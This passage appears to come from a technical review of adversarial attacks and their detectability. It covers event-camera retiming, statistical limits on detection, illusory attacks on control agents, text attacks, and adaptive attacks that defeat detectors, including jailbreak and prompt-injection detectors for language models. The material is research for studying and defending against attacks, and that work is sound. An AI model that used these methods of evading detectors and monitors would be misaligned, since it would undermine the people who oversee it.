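The researchers also trained a model that receives only the window counts. It classified 93.81% of unaltered gestures correctly, and its output on the altered recordings was bit-for-bit identical. The transformer, which receives the finer timing, scored 93.69%. On this dataset, someone worried about this attack could use the coarser model without losing accuracy, although it could still be vulnerable to attacks that change the counts. Someone who ran both models could treat a disagreement between them as a warning.

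An exactly stealthy attack can still move events by a lot. In one training run with ConvSNN, Null shifted events by an average of 180 milliseconds, long enough to matter to an observer with finer timing. When Dipu and colleagues limited each shift to one bin, an average of 42 milliseconds, the attack's success rate fell from 75.7% to 34.7% on ConvSNN but rose from 53.5% to 58.0% on the transformer. A stricter limit can't help an ideal attacker, so the search without that limit must have missed some of the best moves on the transformer.

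Results were similar on DailyDVS-200, a dataset of 200 everyday actions, but ConvSNN classified only 13.55% of the unaltered recordings correctly. The results from a stronger model, which classified 50.21% correctly, are better evidence. Null made that model misclassify 99.28% of the recordings it had originally got right.

### Three meanings of success

Dipu and colleagues separate three quantities that papers on attacks often mix together. The first is raw success, which is the ordinary attack success rate. The other two are fractions of the same recordings.

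The second quantity also limits how much the observer's input may change. They measure that change as

D_A(X, X′) = ‖A(X′) − A(X)‖₁ / ‖A(X)‖₁

which adds up the changes in all the window counts and divides by the total number of events. The stealth-constrained success rate is then

SC-ASR_A(τ) = Pr[the model fails and D_A(X, X′) ≤ τ]

where τ is the largest change allowed. If τ is 0, the observer must receive exactly the same input. The undetected success rate depends on a particular detector with a false-alarm rate of α:

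UASR_α = Pr[the model fails and the detector raises no alarm]

The comparison of five attacks used ConvSNN on DVS Gesture and a detector trained only on unaltered clips, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. "Free" moves events without keeping them in their windows, and Yao and colleagues' attack changes the events directly. The results come from a single training run.

| Attack | Raw success | Success with identical counts | Undetected success | Average change in counts, D_A |
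|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 100.0% | 0% | 98.7% | 0.198 |
| Free | 94.6% | 0% | 92.1% | 0.194 |
| Null | 74.9% | 74.9% | 73.6% | 0 |
| Yao and colleagues | 64.0% | 0% | 35.6% | 0.523 |
| SDA | 40.6% | 0% | 40.6% | 0.010 |

Of the five attacks in this study, Yu and colleagues' has the highest raw and undetected success rates. SDA has the lowest raw success rate, but its undetected success rate is higher than that of Yao and colleagues' attack. Averaging over three training runs reverses that order, with SDA at 34.9% and Yao and colleagues' attack at 36.1%. Null is the only attack that succeeds when the counts must stay identical, with a three-run average of 81.4%.

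That last result is partly due to the study's design. The other attacks were not designed to keep events in their windows, and Dipu and colleagues applied the limit only after generating the altered recordings. They acknowledge that a fair comparison at each value of τ would require rerunning every attack with that limit built in.

An event that changes windows lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so if 10% of the events do this, D_A is at most 0.2. Since the values for Free and for Yu and colleagues' attack are near 0.2, nearly all the events they moved must have left their windows. A small difference in τ can therefore change the ranking. In a separate three-run comparison of the retiming attacks, Null scored 81.6% at every τ. Free scored 1.0% when τ was 0.19 and 95.1% when it was 0.20, while Yu and colleagues' attack went from 23.4% to 62.3%.

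The detector did little better than chance against every attack except Yao and colleagues'. It rated recordings altered by Yu and colleagues' attack as slightly more normal than real ones, although the attack had changed their window counts by about a fifth. A high undetected success rate can therefore mean that the detector is weak. A detector trained on examples of these attacks might do much better, as one did with added bank purchases. But no detector that relies on window counts could lower Null's 74.9%, because it was achieved with identical counts.

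### Changing the observer

The same changes show up when events are counted in different windows. Dipu and colleagues recounted the events in Null's altered recordings for ConvSNN. D_A was 0 with the original windows, 0.081 when the windows started one bin later, and 0.137 when they started four bins later. With windows half as wide, it was 0.144. Since the maximum is about 0.2, roughly seven in ten of the moved events must have crossed the middle of their original window.

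An attacker who knows about the extra observers can try to hide the change from all of them. In the observer-intersection test, Dipu and colleagues ran Null again and required it to preserve the counts for several sets of windows at once.

| Windows starting at | Blind fraction | Success: ConvSNN | Success: SEW-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 0 | 87.5% | 74.9% | 38.0% |
| Bins 0 and 2 | 75.0% | 61.9% | 29.5% |
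| Bins 0, 2 and 4 | 62.5% | 37.2% | 20.7% |

ConvSNN's 74.9% matches its result in a single training run, while the 81.56% in the main test averages three runs, including that one. Two extra sets of windows halved ConvSNN's failures, but the attack's success against the GRU stayed close to its maximum. The smaller blind space evidently still contains many changes that fool the GRU, so Dipu and colleagues don't present extra observers as a general defence.

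Random time windows are harder for an attacker to plan for. Null's altered recordings gave different counts from the originals in about 97.5% of the random divisions of time tested. But a real defender doesn't have the original to compare with, so a changed count helps only if it also looks unusual, which D_A doesn't measure.

In a simulation by Dipu and colleagues, a detector needed the actual window widths to find a hidden change. They made the rate of events rise and fall exactly once per window, so that the average count stayed the same, and then varied the window widths at random. A detector that used the actual widths scored 0.97 with moderate variation and 0.999 with more, where 0.5 is chance. One that assumed the usual width stayed at chance. The streams were artificial and had a known pattern, which is much easier to look for than Null's scattered moves.

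All of these attacks are digital. Null's attacker has to edit the timestamps after the sensor records them and before any program receives them, and Dipu and colleagues don't claim that anyone could produce the same effect by changing the scene. Büchel and colleagues came closer to a physical attack by designing patches of flickering events that a light source in front of the camera might produce. They added these patches to existing recordings and ran the altered recordings on the chip. Success ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which gesture the patch was meant to imitate. The patches need many more events than SpikeFool does, and people nearby would probably notice a light flickering at the camera.

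## Can undetectability be defined without a distance?

The event-camera attack Null is undetectable to a program because it leaves the program's input unchanged. A looser definition requires only that altered inputs, as a group, look like ordinary ones. Let P be the distribution of ordinary inputs, meaning how often each possible input occurs, and Q the distribution of altered inputs. The altered inputs are statistically undetectable if no test can distinguish Q from P. This definition doesn't require comparing an altered input with its original.

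### The best any detector can do

A detector's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of altered inputs that it flags. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Suppose a detector sees only the number of typos in a message:

| Typos | Ordinary messages | Altered messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| One | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
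| Two | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Three or more | 10% | 15% | +5 points |

If the detector flags every message with at least two typos, its TPR is 40% and its FPR is 30%. No other rule can produce a gap of more than 10 points, because this one flags exactly the messages that are more common among the altered ones. This largest possible gap is the total variation distance (TV):

TV(P, Q) = max |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

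The maximum is over every possible set of inputs A. The inputs that a detector flags are one such set, so for any detector

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q)

Total variation (TV) is still a distance, but between two populations instead of two inputs. If the TV is 0.1, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can catch at most 15% of altered inputs. Some detectors can't reach that limit. A detector that uses only typo counts does best at the same false alarm rate by flagging a random half of the messages with three or more typos, which catches 7.5% of the altered messages.

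In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives a related limit for a test with equal numbers of ordinary and altered inputs. No algorithm can have an error rate below ½(1 − TV), which is 45% when TV is 0.1, because the errors come from inputs that occur in both populations.

Researchers often summarise a detector with its AUROC, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random altered input gets a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Since TPR can't exceed FPR + TV, or 1, the area under the highest possible curve is

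AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) applied this result to machine-written text in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, but it holds for any two distributions. With a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.595. The typo counts give 0.55.

### Seeing more than one input

An observer who receives several inputs from the same source can do better. If TV is 0.1, it is possible to pair ordinary inputs with altered ones so that 90% of the pairs are identical. In five independent pairs, the chance that at least one pair differs is no more than 5 × 0.1. The TV between batches of five is therefore at most 0.5, and a detector that raises false alarms on 5% of ordinary batches can catch at most 55% of altered ones. (The exact chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, which lowers this limit to 46%.)

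*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) proves that the total variation (TV) distance between batches grows at least roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, until it gets close to 1. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) concludes that even a small difference becomes detectable with enough samples. The number needed is on the order of 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single input, so a TV of 0.1 requires about a hundred samples. An attacker may therefore be safe sending one altered review but not hundreds. Only a TV of exactly 0 protects an attacker no matter how many inputs the observer sees.

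Any working detector gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between original and altered data. The people in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suspected altered reviews about 39 percentage points more often than untouched ones, so the TV between the two groups was at least about 0.39. Kim and colleagues' detectors were right 62% of the time against the TIA attack on one kind of network. With equal numbers of original and altered series, an accuracy of a implies a TV of at least 2a − 1, which is 0.24 here.

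A detector's failure to catch an attack doesn't set an upper limit on how detectable the attack is, because the detector may be a poor one, as Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. Experiments can therefore disprove a claim that an attack is undetectable, but they can't prove it, however many detectors the attack evades.

The claim also depends on which inputs count as ordinary. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a mathematician, a schoolchild and someone writing in a second language write differently. An altered review might stand out among reviews by professional critics but not among reviews by hurried customers. If some honest writers' texts are within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the altered ones, a detector that catches 80% of altered texts must also flag at least 75% of those writers' texts.

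### An ordinary input can be far from its original

Suppose a thermometer reports temperatures in steps of half a degree, and an attacker adds 0.1 to every reading. Each altered reading is close to its original, but the thermometer would never report a value such as 20.6. A program could detect every altered reading with no false alarms, so TV is 1. If the attacker instead replaces each reading with a random one from the thermometer's archive, an altered reading may be 15 degrees off and still look ordinary. TV is then 0 for an observer who sees one reading at a time, though someone who sees the readings in order would notice the temperature jumping erratically.

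A matching distribution doesn't establish validity either. An attacker could take a collection with equal numbers of friendly and hostile film reviews and swap each hostile review for a friendly one, and vice versa. The collection as a whole would stay the same, so no test could detect the swap from the reviews alone. But a classifier that labels the new reviews by what they say would be right, so the attacker wouldn't have produced any adversarial examples.

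### False observations that obey the laws of physics

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) applies the statistical definition to agents that make a series of decisions, such as a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The attacker changes what the agent observes but not the environment itself. The attack is harder to hide than a change to a single image, because each observation must be consistent with the earlier ones and with the agent's actions.

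They compare whole sequences of observations and actions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

An ε-illusory attack lowers the agent's reward as far as it can while keeping this KL divergence at or below ε. TV is never more than √(KL/2), so an ε of 0.02 guarantees a TV of at most 0.1. If ε is 0, the attack is a "perfect" illusory attack and no test can detect it from the agent's observations and actions.

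Their simplest example has two starting states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The agent sees the state and picks one of two actions. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the average reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees the rarer state twice as often as it should. In a perfect attack, the attacker always misreports the rarer state and misreports the more common one half the time. The agent then sees the rarer state in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of cases, as it would without an attack. Its average reward is 1/6, so the attacker does slightly less damage by staying hidden.

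The researchers then tested attacks on four simulated control tasks. Their perfect attack reports a mirror image of the true starting position, then simulates how that false world would respond to the agent's actions. In a pole-balancing task, if the real pole leans left, the agent sees one that leans right and balances that one while the real pole falls. Every observation may be far from the truth, but the false sequences are as common as real ones because the starting positions are symmetric.

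They also trained an ε-illusory attack. Because the KL divergence is difficult to compute, in practice this attack penalises the squared difference between each false observation and the one physics predicts from the previous false observation. This penalty is still a distance, but it is measured from a prediction instead of from the original observation.

The agent's detector was trained on normal sequences and set to a false alarm rate of about 3%. The only limit on the standard attack in the table was how much it could change each observation, and the trained illusory attack had the same limit.

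| Task | Flagged: standard | Flagged: trained illusory | Flagged: perfect | Reward: no attack | Reward: standard | Reward: trained illusory | Reward: perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% | −189 | −1,387 | −980 | −1,205 |
| CartPole | 100% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 500 | 9 | 11 | 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 0% | 2.9% | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 | 6 |
| Hopper | 95.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 958 | −762 | −261 | 679 |

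Hiding barely reduced the damage the attacker could do in CartPole, the pole-balancing task. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, the perfect attack did much less damage than the standard one.

The detector flagged 3.1% of real HalfCheetah sequences but 0% of the altered ones, which is a sign that the altered sequences differ from real ones. Someone watching many sequences could notice the lack of alarms. A truly undetectable attack should be flagged about as often as real sequences are, as the perfect attack was at 2.9%.

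Even a perfect attack is hidden only from someone who relies on the observations the attacker controls. A second sensor that the attacker doesn't control would show the pole falling. The attacker also needs an accurate simulation of the environment, which is easy to get here because these tasks are already simulated.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran a test with ten graduate students. The students watched a video of each of two systems working normally, then judged 42 short clips and marked any in which the system seemed different. They marked 34.2% of the normal clips and 32.4% of those with the trained illusory attack, compared with 81.4% and 83.3% for two standard attacks. The test didn't include the perfect attack.

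The researchers conclude that the students could not tell illusory attacks from normal behaviour. The difference between illusory and standard attacks is convincingly large, but the test could easily have missed a ten-point gap between illusory and normal clips. The percentages for the separate tasks all fit 54 answers (six clips each for nine people), so one student's answers may be missing.

### Statistical traces in altered text

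Attacks on text often leave traces in the model they fool. *DA3* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) examines two of these traces, one of which is the model's confidence, the probability it gives its chosen answer. On a dataset where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, it was more than 90% confident about most originals but less than 60% confident about most texts altered by BERT-Attack. This is probably because the attack stops as soon as the answer changes, which leaves many texts just over the boundary between two classes.

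The other trace is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data:

√( (x − μ) C⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ )

Here x is the vector the model computes for the text, μ is the average vector for the training data, and C records how much the vectors vary and which of their values vary together. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 counts as 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The distance is measured from a population of texts, so the detector doesn't need the original text.

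Wang and colleagues built a detector from each trace and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model and passed the detector. They also designed an attack, DA3, that learns to choose replacement words that keep confidence high and Mahalanobis distance low. These are the results for a BERT classifier:

| Attack | Reviews: fooled model | Also passed confidence check | Also passed distance check | Pairs: fooled model | Also passed confidence check | Also passed distance check |
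|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 58.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% | 89.1% | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 53.5% | 91.9% | 96.7% | 58.4% | 91.6% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.9% | 57.6% | 80.8% | 88.6% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| A2T | 40.3% | 20.7% | 11.8% | 64.8% | 46.7% | 26.5% |
| DA3 | 77.2% | 54.2% | 75.1% | 99.2% | 74.9% | 93.3% |

The paper describes earlier attacks as easy to detect, which is only partly true. On film-review sentences, the confidence check caught about 42% of BERT-Attack's successes, but the distance check caught only 6%. The distance check caught 31% on sentence pairs, even though Wang and colleagues' plots show a smaller shift there. The average shift is a poor predictor of how many texts will cross a strict threshold.

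DA3 did best on the sentence pairs. On the reviews, however, DeepWordBug got more texts past the confidence check, although it isn't designed to evade detection. DeepWordBug misspells words, so a spelling checker would probably catch many of the texts that the confidence check missed.

The paper says the thresholds correspond to a 99% false-positive rate on the training data. This must be a mistake for 1%, because a detector with a 99% rate would flag nearly every original. The rate on new texts may be somewhat higher than 1%, since models tend to be more confident about texts they trained on.

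Three people also rated 50 pairs of original and DA3 texts from each dataset. The altered texts scored slightly lower for grammar, at 4.12 against 4.37 out of 5 for reviews and 4.62 against 4.86 for sentence pairs. The raters did not say whether any text looked altered, so these ratings are weak evidence that the paper met its aim of making changes people can't perceive.

Other detectors examine the words themselves. A perplexity detector flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, often because an attack has swapped in odd words. A word-frequency detector relies on the fact that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. The one in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) replaces rare words with more common ones of similar meaning, then checks whether the classifier's confidence in its original prediction drops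 sharply. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) instead uses the classifier's internal features to flag texts in regions where ordinary texts are scarce, which doesn't require examples of each attack.

All of these signs also have innocent causes. Slang, technical terms and typing mistakes can raise perplexity. Low perplexity is no more reliable as a sign of machine-written text. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors, several of which relied on perplexity, wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native English speakers. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained machine-written words.

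### When the attacker knows about the detector

Total variation helps explain why adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector, are a problem. A detector's success against an old attack shows that the old Q differs from P, but an adaptive attacker can choose a new Q. The new inputs only need to fool the model and fall outside the set that the detector flags, and they can be unusual in other ways.

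Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten image detectors they tested. Two of the detectors caught about 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attack ignored them. When the attack was designed to fool the detector as well as the classifier, it succeeded every time. Evading one of the two raised the average L2 change only from 2.05 to 2.26. Carlini and Wagner could also defeat detectors whose settings they didn't know, by training similar ones themselves.

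Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a detector handles every change up to a distance ε, by either rejecting the altered input or classifying it correctly. It is then possible to build a classifier that gets every input right within ε/2, without rejecting any:

1. Take an input x′ that lies within ε/2 of an original x.
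2. Search everything within ε/2 of x′ for an input that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because x is in range and the detector accepts it.
3. Use the detector's label for that input. The input is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the label is correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument is a useful check on claims about detectors. One image detector's published results implied 75% accuracy under L2 changes of up to 2.9. By Tramèr's argument, a classifier could then reach 75% accuracy under changes of up to 1.45, but the best known classifier at the time reached only 30% at that size. Twelve of the 14 detectors he examined implied a similar breakthrough. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, so the more likely explanation is that stronger attacks would have beaten them.

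The last step needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two inputs is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Edit distance obeys it, but dynamic time warping doesn't. Under dynamic time warping, the distance from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1) is 1 and the distance from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 1, 1) is 0, but the distance from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 1) is 3. Tramèr's argument therefore doesn't apply to time-series detectors whose limits use dynamic time warping.

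Later work on language models, mostly on jailbreaks and prompt injections, has found much the same weakness. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections hide instructions in material the model reads. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies of adaptive attacks, one with success rates above 50% against eight defences and the other with rates above 90% against twelve. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks got past every detector tested, even when the researchers combined several. The researchers still considered detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

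*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can reduce detectors' true-positive rates to nearly zero, while harmless prompts that resemble attacks cause false alarms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* suggests relying on features an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from.

Avoiding a detector can still make an attack weaker. Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied this for attacks that add harmful examples to a model's training data, which is a different problem from altering an input to a finished model. The attacker maximises

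W − φΛ

where W is the damage, Λ measures how much the added example stands out from the rest, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about hiding. In a test on artificial data, adding one harmful example to 50 ordinary ones cut a classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender discarded examples that were too far from all the others, the attacker could reduce accuracy only to about 94%. A strict filter has a cost for the defender as well, because it also throws out honest data when conditions change.

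## How much does an attack's success rate depend on the constraint?

Most of an attack's success can come from a loose definition of what counts as a small change. The synonym attack TextFooler fooled BERT on 93.2% of customer reviews from Yelp. When Morris and colleagues kept its search method but required closer synonyms and correct grammar, the attack fooled BERT on only 5.3%.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler and reported that it beat earlier attacks while preserving a text's meaning, grammar and correct label. Morris and colleagues checked this for TextFooler and for GeneticAttack, an older attack that breeds altered texts over many generations and keeps the most promising ones.

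For each combination of attack and dataset, ten people compared each of 100 successful alterations with its original. They rated whether the meaning had survived on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", and TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. In a separate test with single sentences from film reviews, people thought a computer had altered 57.0% of TextFooler's sentences and 18.6% of the originals, so they were right 69.2% of the time.

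### Tightening the rules

Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that matched people's judgement. They asked people whether swapping one word for another would preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. They also generated texts with five limits on sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98, where people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The new version, TextFooler-Adjusted, also rejects any change that adds an error LanguageTool can find.

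| Texts | Success: original rules | Success: strict rules | Meaning kept: original rules | Meaning kept: strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

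People's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, which is still better than guessing.

To find out which rule mattered most, the researchers removed one at a time. These are the resulting success rates:

| Rule removed | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
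| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

(The paper gives MNLI as 14.8% in one place and 14.3% in another.)

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the 0.98 limit on sentence similarity still applied. The length of the reviews is probably part of the reason, since one bad word hardly changes the vector for a long text. On Rotten Tomatoes, where sentences average only about 20 words, the sentence limit held the attack to 52.9%.

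### The same rules for both searches

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the GeneticAttack paper reported for its own attack. But TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75, so TextFooler's higher rate could have come from a better search method or just from the looser constraint.

Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same rules on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes sentences. Under TextFooler's rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's own search 91.1%. Under the strict rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The apparent ranking of the two methods was therefore wrong, although the gap under the strict rules is small enough to be chance. Changing the rules changed the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while changing the search method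 changed it by less than 4.

GeneticAttack's search also needed far more queries, about 3,200 per text under the loose rules compared with 77 for TextFooler's. A fair comparison should probably hold queries constant too. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) comes close, comparing attacks under identical constraints and reporting their query counts. On Rotten Tomatoes, its own method succeeded 85.5% of the time with an average of 48 queries, while a rival that used a similar number succeeded 67.7% of the time.

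Not everyone has adopted this practice. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents another genetic search, GAversary, which reduced BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 84.24% to 19.51%. BAE reduced it only to 36.49%. But GAversary has no limit on similarity and changed 20.7% of the words, while BAE has a strict limit and changed 13.7%. In one review, GAversary turned "naturally dramatic" into "naturally whopping". Its search may well be better, as GeneticAttack's was, but this experiment can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of having no similarity limit.

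### Later tests and newer models

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found that much of TextFooler's success comes from its program comparing each new version of a text with the previous one, as BAE also does, which lets the text drift from the original. Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare each version with the original instead, and then raised the limits.

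| TextFooler's rules | Success: news items | Success: Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on sentence similarity | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| As published (words 0.5, sentences 0.878) | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| Same limits, compared with the original | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| Words 0.7, sentences 0.90 | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| Words 0.8, sentences 0.90 | 7.51% | 11.09% |

The published limit on sentence similarity had almost no effect. Measuring similarity against the correct text lowered the attack's success rate on news items by 60 percentage points, with both thresholds unchanged.

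Hauser and colleagues also estimated how many successful attacks preserve the meaning. People judged single replacements in a short stretch of text, and on average at least somewhat agreed that the meaning had survived for 24% of TextFooler's replacements. If q is this share and p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ

An attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid, which falls to about 6% with two replacements and about 1% with three. The average over all of TextFooler's successful attacks is around 4%. The estimates for three other attacks were lower, so the paper concludes that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning.

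That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The formula treats replacements as independent, but good ones may cluster in texts that are easy to alter, so more texts would have only good replacements than the formula predicts. Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimate is instead too optimistic, partly because people grow less forgiving as changes add up. The standard is also stricter than keeping the correct label. Changing "a superb film" to "a decent film" alters the meaning but still leaves a favourable review. In the large human survey of 2023, people gave the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews.

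Newer attacks have language models rewrite whole sentences, and the gap between raw and valid success can be even larger. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on fact-checking models, which compare a claim with evidence. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrote 400 false claims, and an attack succeeded if the fact-checker no longer called the claim refuted. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, but the date in the evidence was 2007. Mistral-7B changed the year to 2007, and the fact-checker stopped refuting the claim. The usual definition counts this as a successful attack, even though the rewrite corrected the error.

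Cen and colleagues therefore check whether the rewrite still implies every part of the original claim, including dates and quantities. Their automatic check matched human judgements on 87.5% of 400 pairs. They also tried two ordinary filters, for sentence similarity and fluency.

| Rewriting method | Fact-checker | Raw success | Similarity filter | Fluency filter | Claim preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
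| Omit details, Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.40% | 32.00% | 48.00% | 0.27% |
| Omit details, GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 41.07% | 40.27% | 20.53% | 2.13% |
| Complex rewrite, Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.03% | 60.73% | 89.43% | 15.11% |
| Complex rewrite, GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.10% | 55.29% | 56.19% | 51.66% |

In the first row, 294 of 375 attacks fooled the fact-checker, but only one of those 294 preserved the claim. This is an extreme case, because the method leaves out details. The last two rows matter more. Mistral seems much the better attacker, and it stays ahead under either ordinary filter, but GPT-4.1 is more than three times as successful when attacks must also preserve the claim.

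Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 successful rewrites that had lost the original claim. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still fooled the fact-checker.

A weak attack can still fail when its constraints are loosened. Sultana and colleagues tested PromptAttack, which has a language model make small edits, on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Even with no limits on similarity or the share of words changed, its success rate didn't exceed 1.15% on any of five datasets.

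Their own two attacks rewrite whole messages, and which one succeeded more often depended on the model. On text-message spam, the simpler attack had a success rate of 74.0%, against 63.5% for the more elaborate one, when Llama was both the target and the judge of similarity. Many of the simpler attack's texts were the fragments that Llama had rated too highly. When GPT-4o filled both roles, the elaborate attack succeeded more often, at 51.5% against 25.3%. The target changed along with the judge, so the stricter judging may not explain the whole reversal.

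### Correcting a reported success rate

Suppose a paper reports that its attack succeeds 90% of the time, but the attacker also needs readers to understand the text correctly and not suspect it. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' 2023 survey, people gave the correct label to 71.86% of altered reviews and did not suspect 39.67% of them. If these figures apply to the attack, at most 39.67% of attempts meet all three requirements.

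The answer depends on how far the two groups overlap. At most, every unsuspected review also kept its label, so 39.67% pass both tests. At worst, no review failed both tests. Then 28.14% have the wrong label and another 60.33% arouse suspicion, which leaves 11.53%. The true success rate is therefore between

0.90 × 11.53% ≈ 10% and 0.90 × 39.67% ≈ 36%

If the two kinds of failure were independent, the figure would be about 26%. Confusing texts may fail both tests, which would raise it, but BAE's fluent replacements often changed the label without arousing suspicion, which would lower it. The survey's raw answers would show the real overlap.

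The correction also needs a baseline, because people mislabelled 11.22% of the untouched reviews and suspected that 21.43% had been altered. By the same reasoning, only 67% to 79% of untouched reviews pass both tests. An attack that fooled the model 90% of the time with text that looked just as ordinary would therefore score 61% to 71%, and the 10% to 36% should be judged against that range.

These figures are only illustrative, because the survey mixed nine attacks and, by design, included small and large changes in roughly equal numbers. A real attack might not produce that balance. The right correction also depends on the threat model: if the attacker doesn't care about raising suspicion, only the label matters, and the corrected rate is 65%.

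### Why equal budgets are not equal

Two perturbation budgets with the same number can allow very different changes if they use different measures. The two sentence-similarity thresholds in Morris and colleagues' experiment, 0.878 and 0.98, are on different scales. TextFooler measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, while the stricter version used a BERT model fine-tuned to judge similarity. The experiment compares the attack under two sets of rules, but it doesn't measure how much stricter one is than the other.

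No formula can convert a budget under one measure into a budget under another. In one comparison in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the Charmer attack edited an average of 1.55 characters and TextFooler edited 7.42, yet their average similarity scores were 0.86 and 0.88. A budget of two character edits would therefore allow the typical Charmer text and exclude the typical TextFooler text, while a minimum similarity of 0.87 would do the reverse.

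As with time series, a fair comparison would first calibrate both measures against the same observer. Morris and colleagues did something similar for meaning, but few others have.

Plotting success against the budget also helps, because the success rate at a single budget can mislead. For example, attack A might succeed on 30% of texts and attack B on 10% when each may change 5% of the words, but A on 35% and B on 90% when each may change 20%. A paper that tested only one of these budgets would recommend A at 5% but B at 20%.

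Li and colleagues plotted such curves for five attacks. BERT's accuracy on news items fell as the attacks chose from more candidate replacements per word, but hardly fell further beyond 50 candidates. Papers more often report one point per attack. *PivotAttack* (2026), for example, lists success rates and the share of words changed with a limit of 100 queries.

Researchers should rerun the attack at each budget, as with the event-camera attacks, instead of discarding the results that exceed it. Cen and colleagues applied their check only after the rewriting, so their figures may understate what an attacker could do with feedback from the check.

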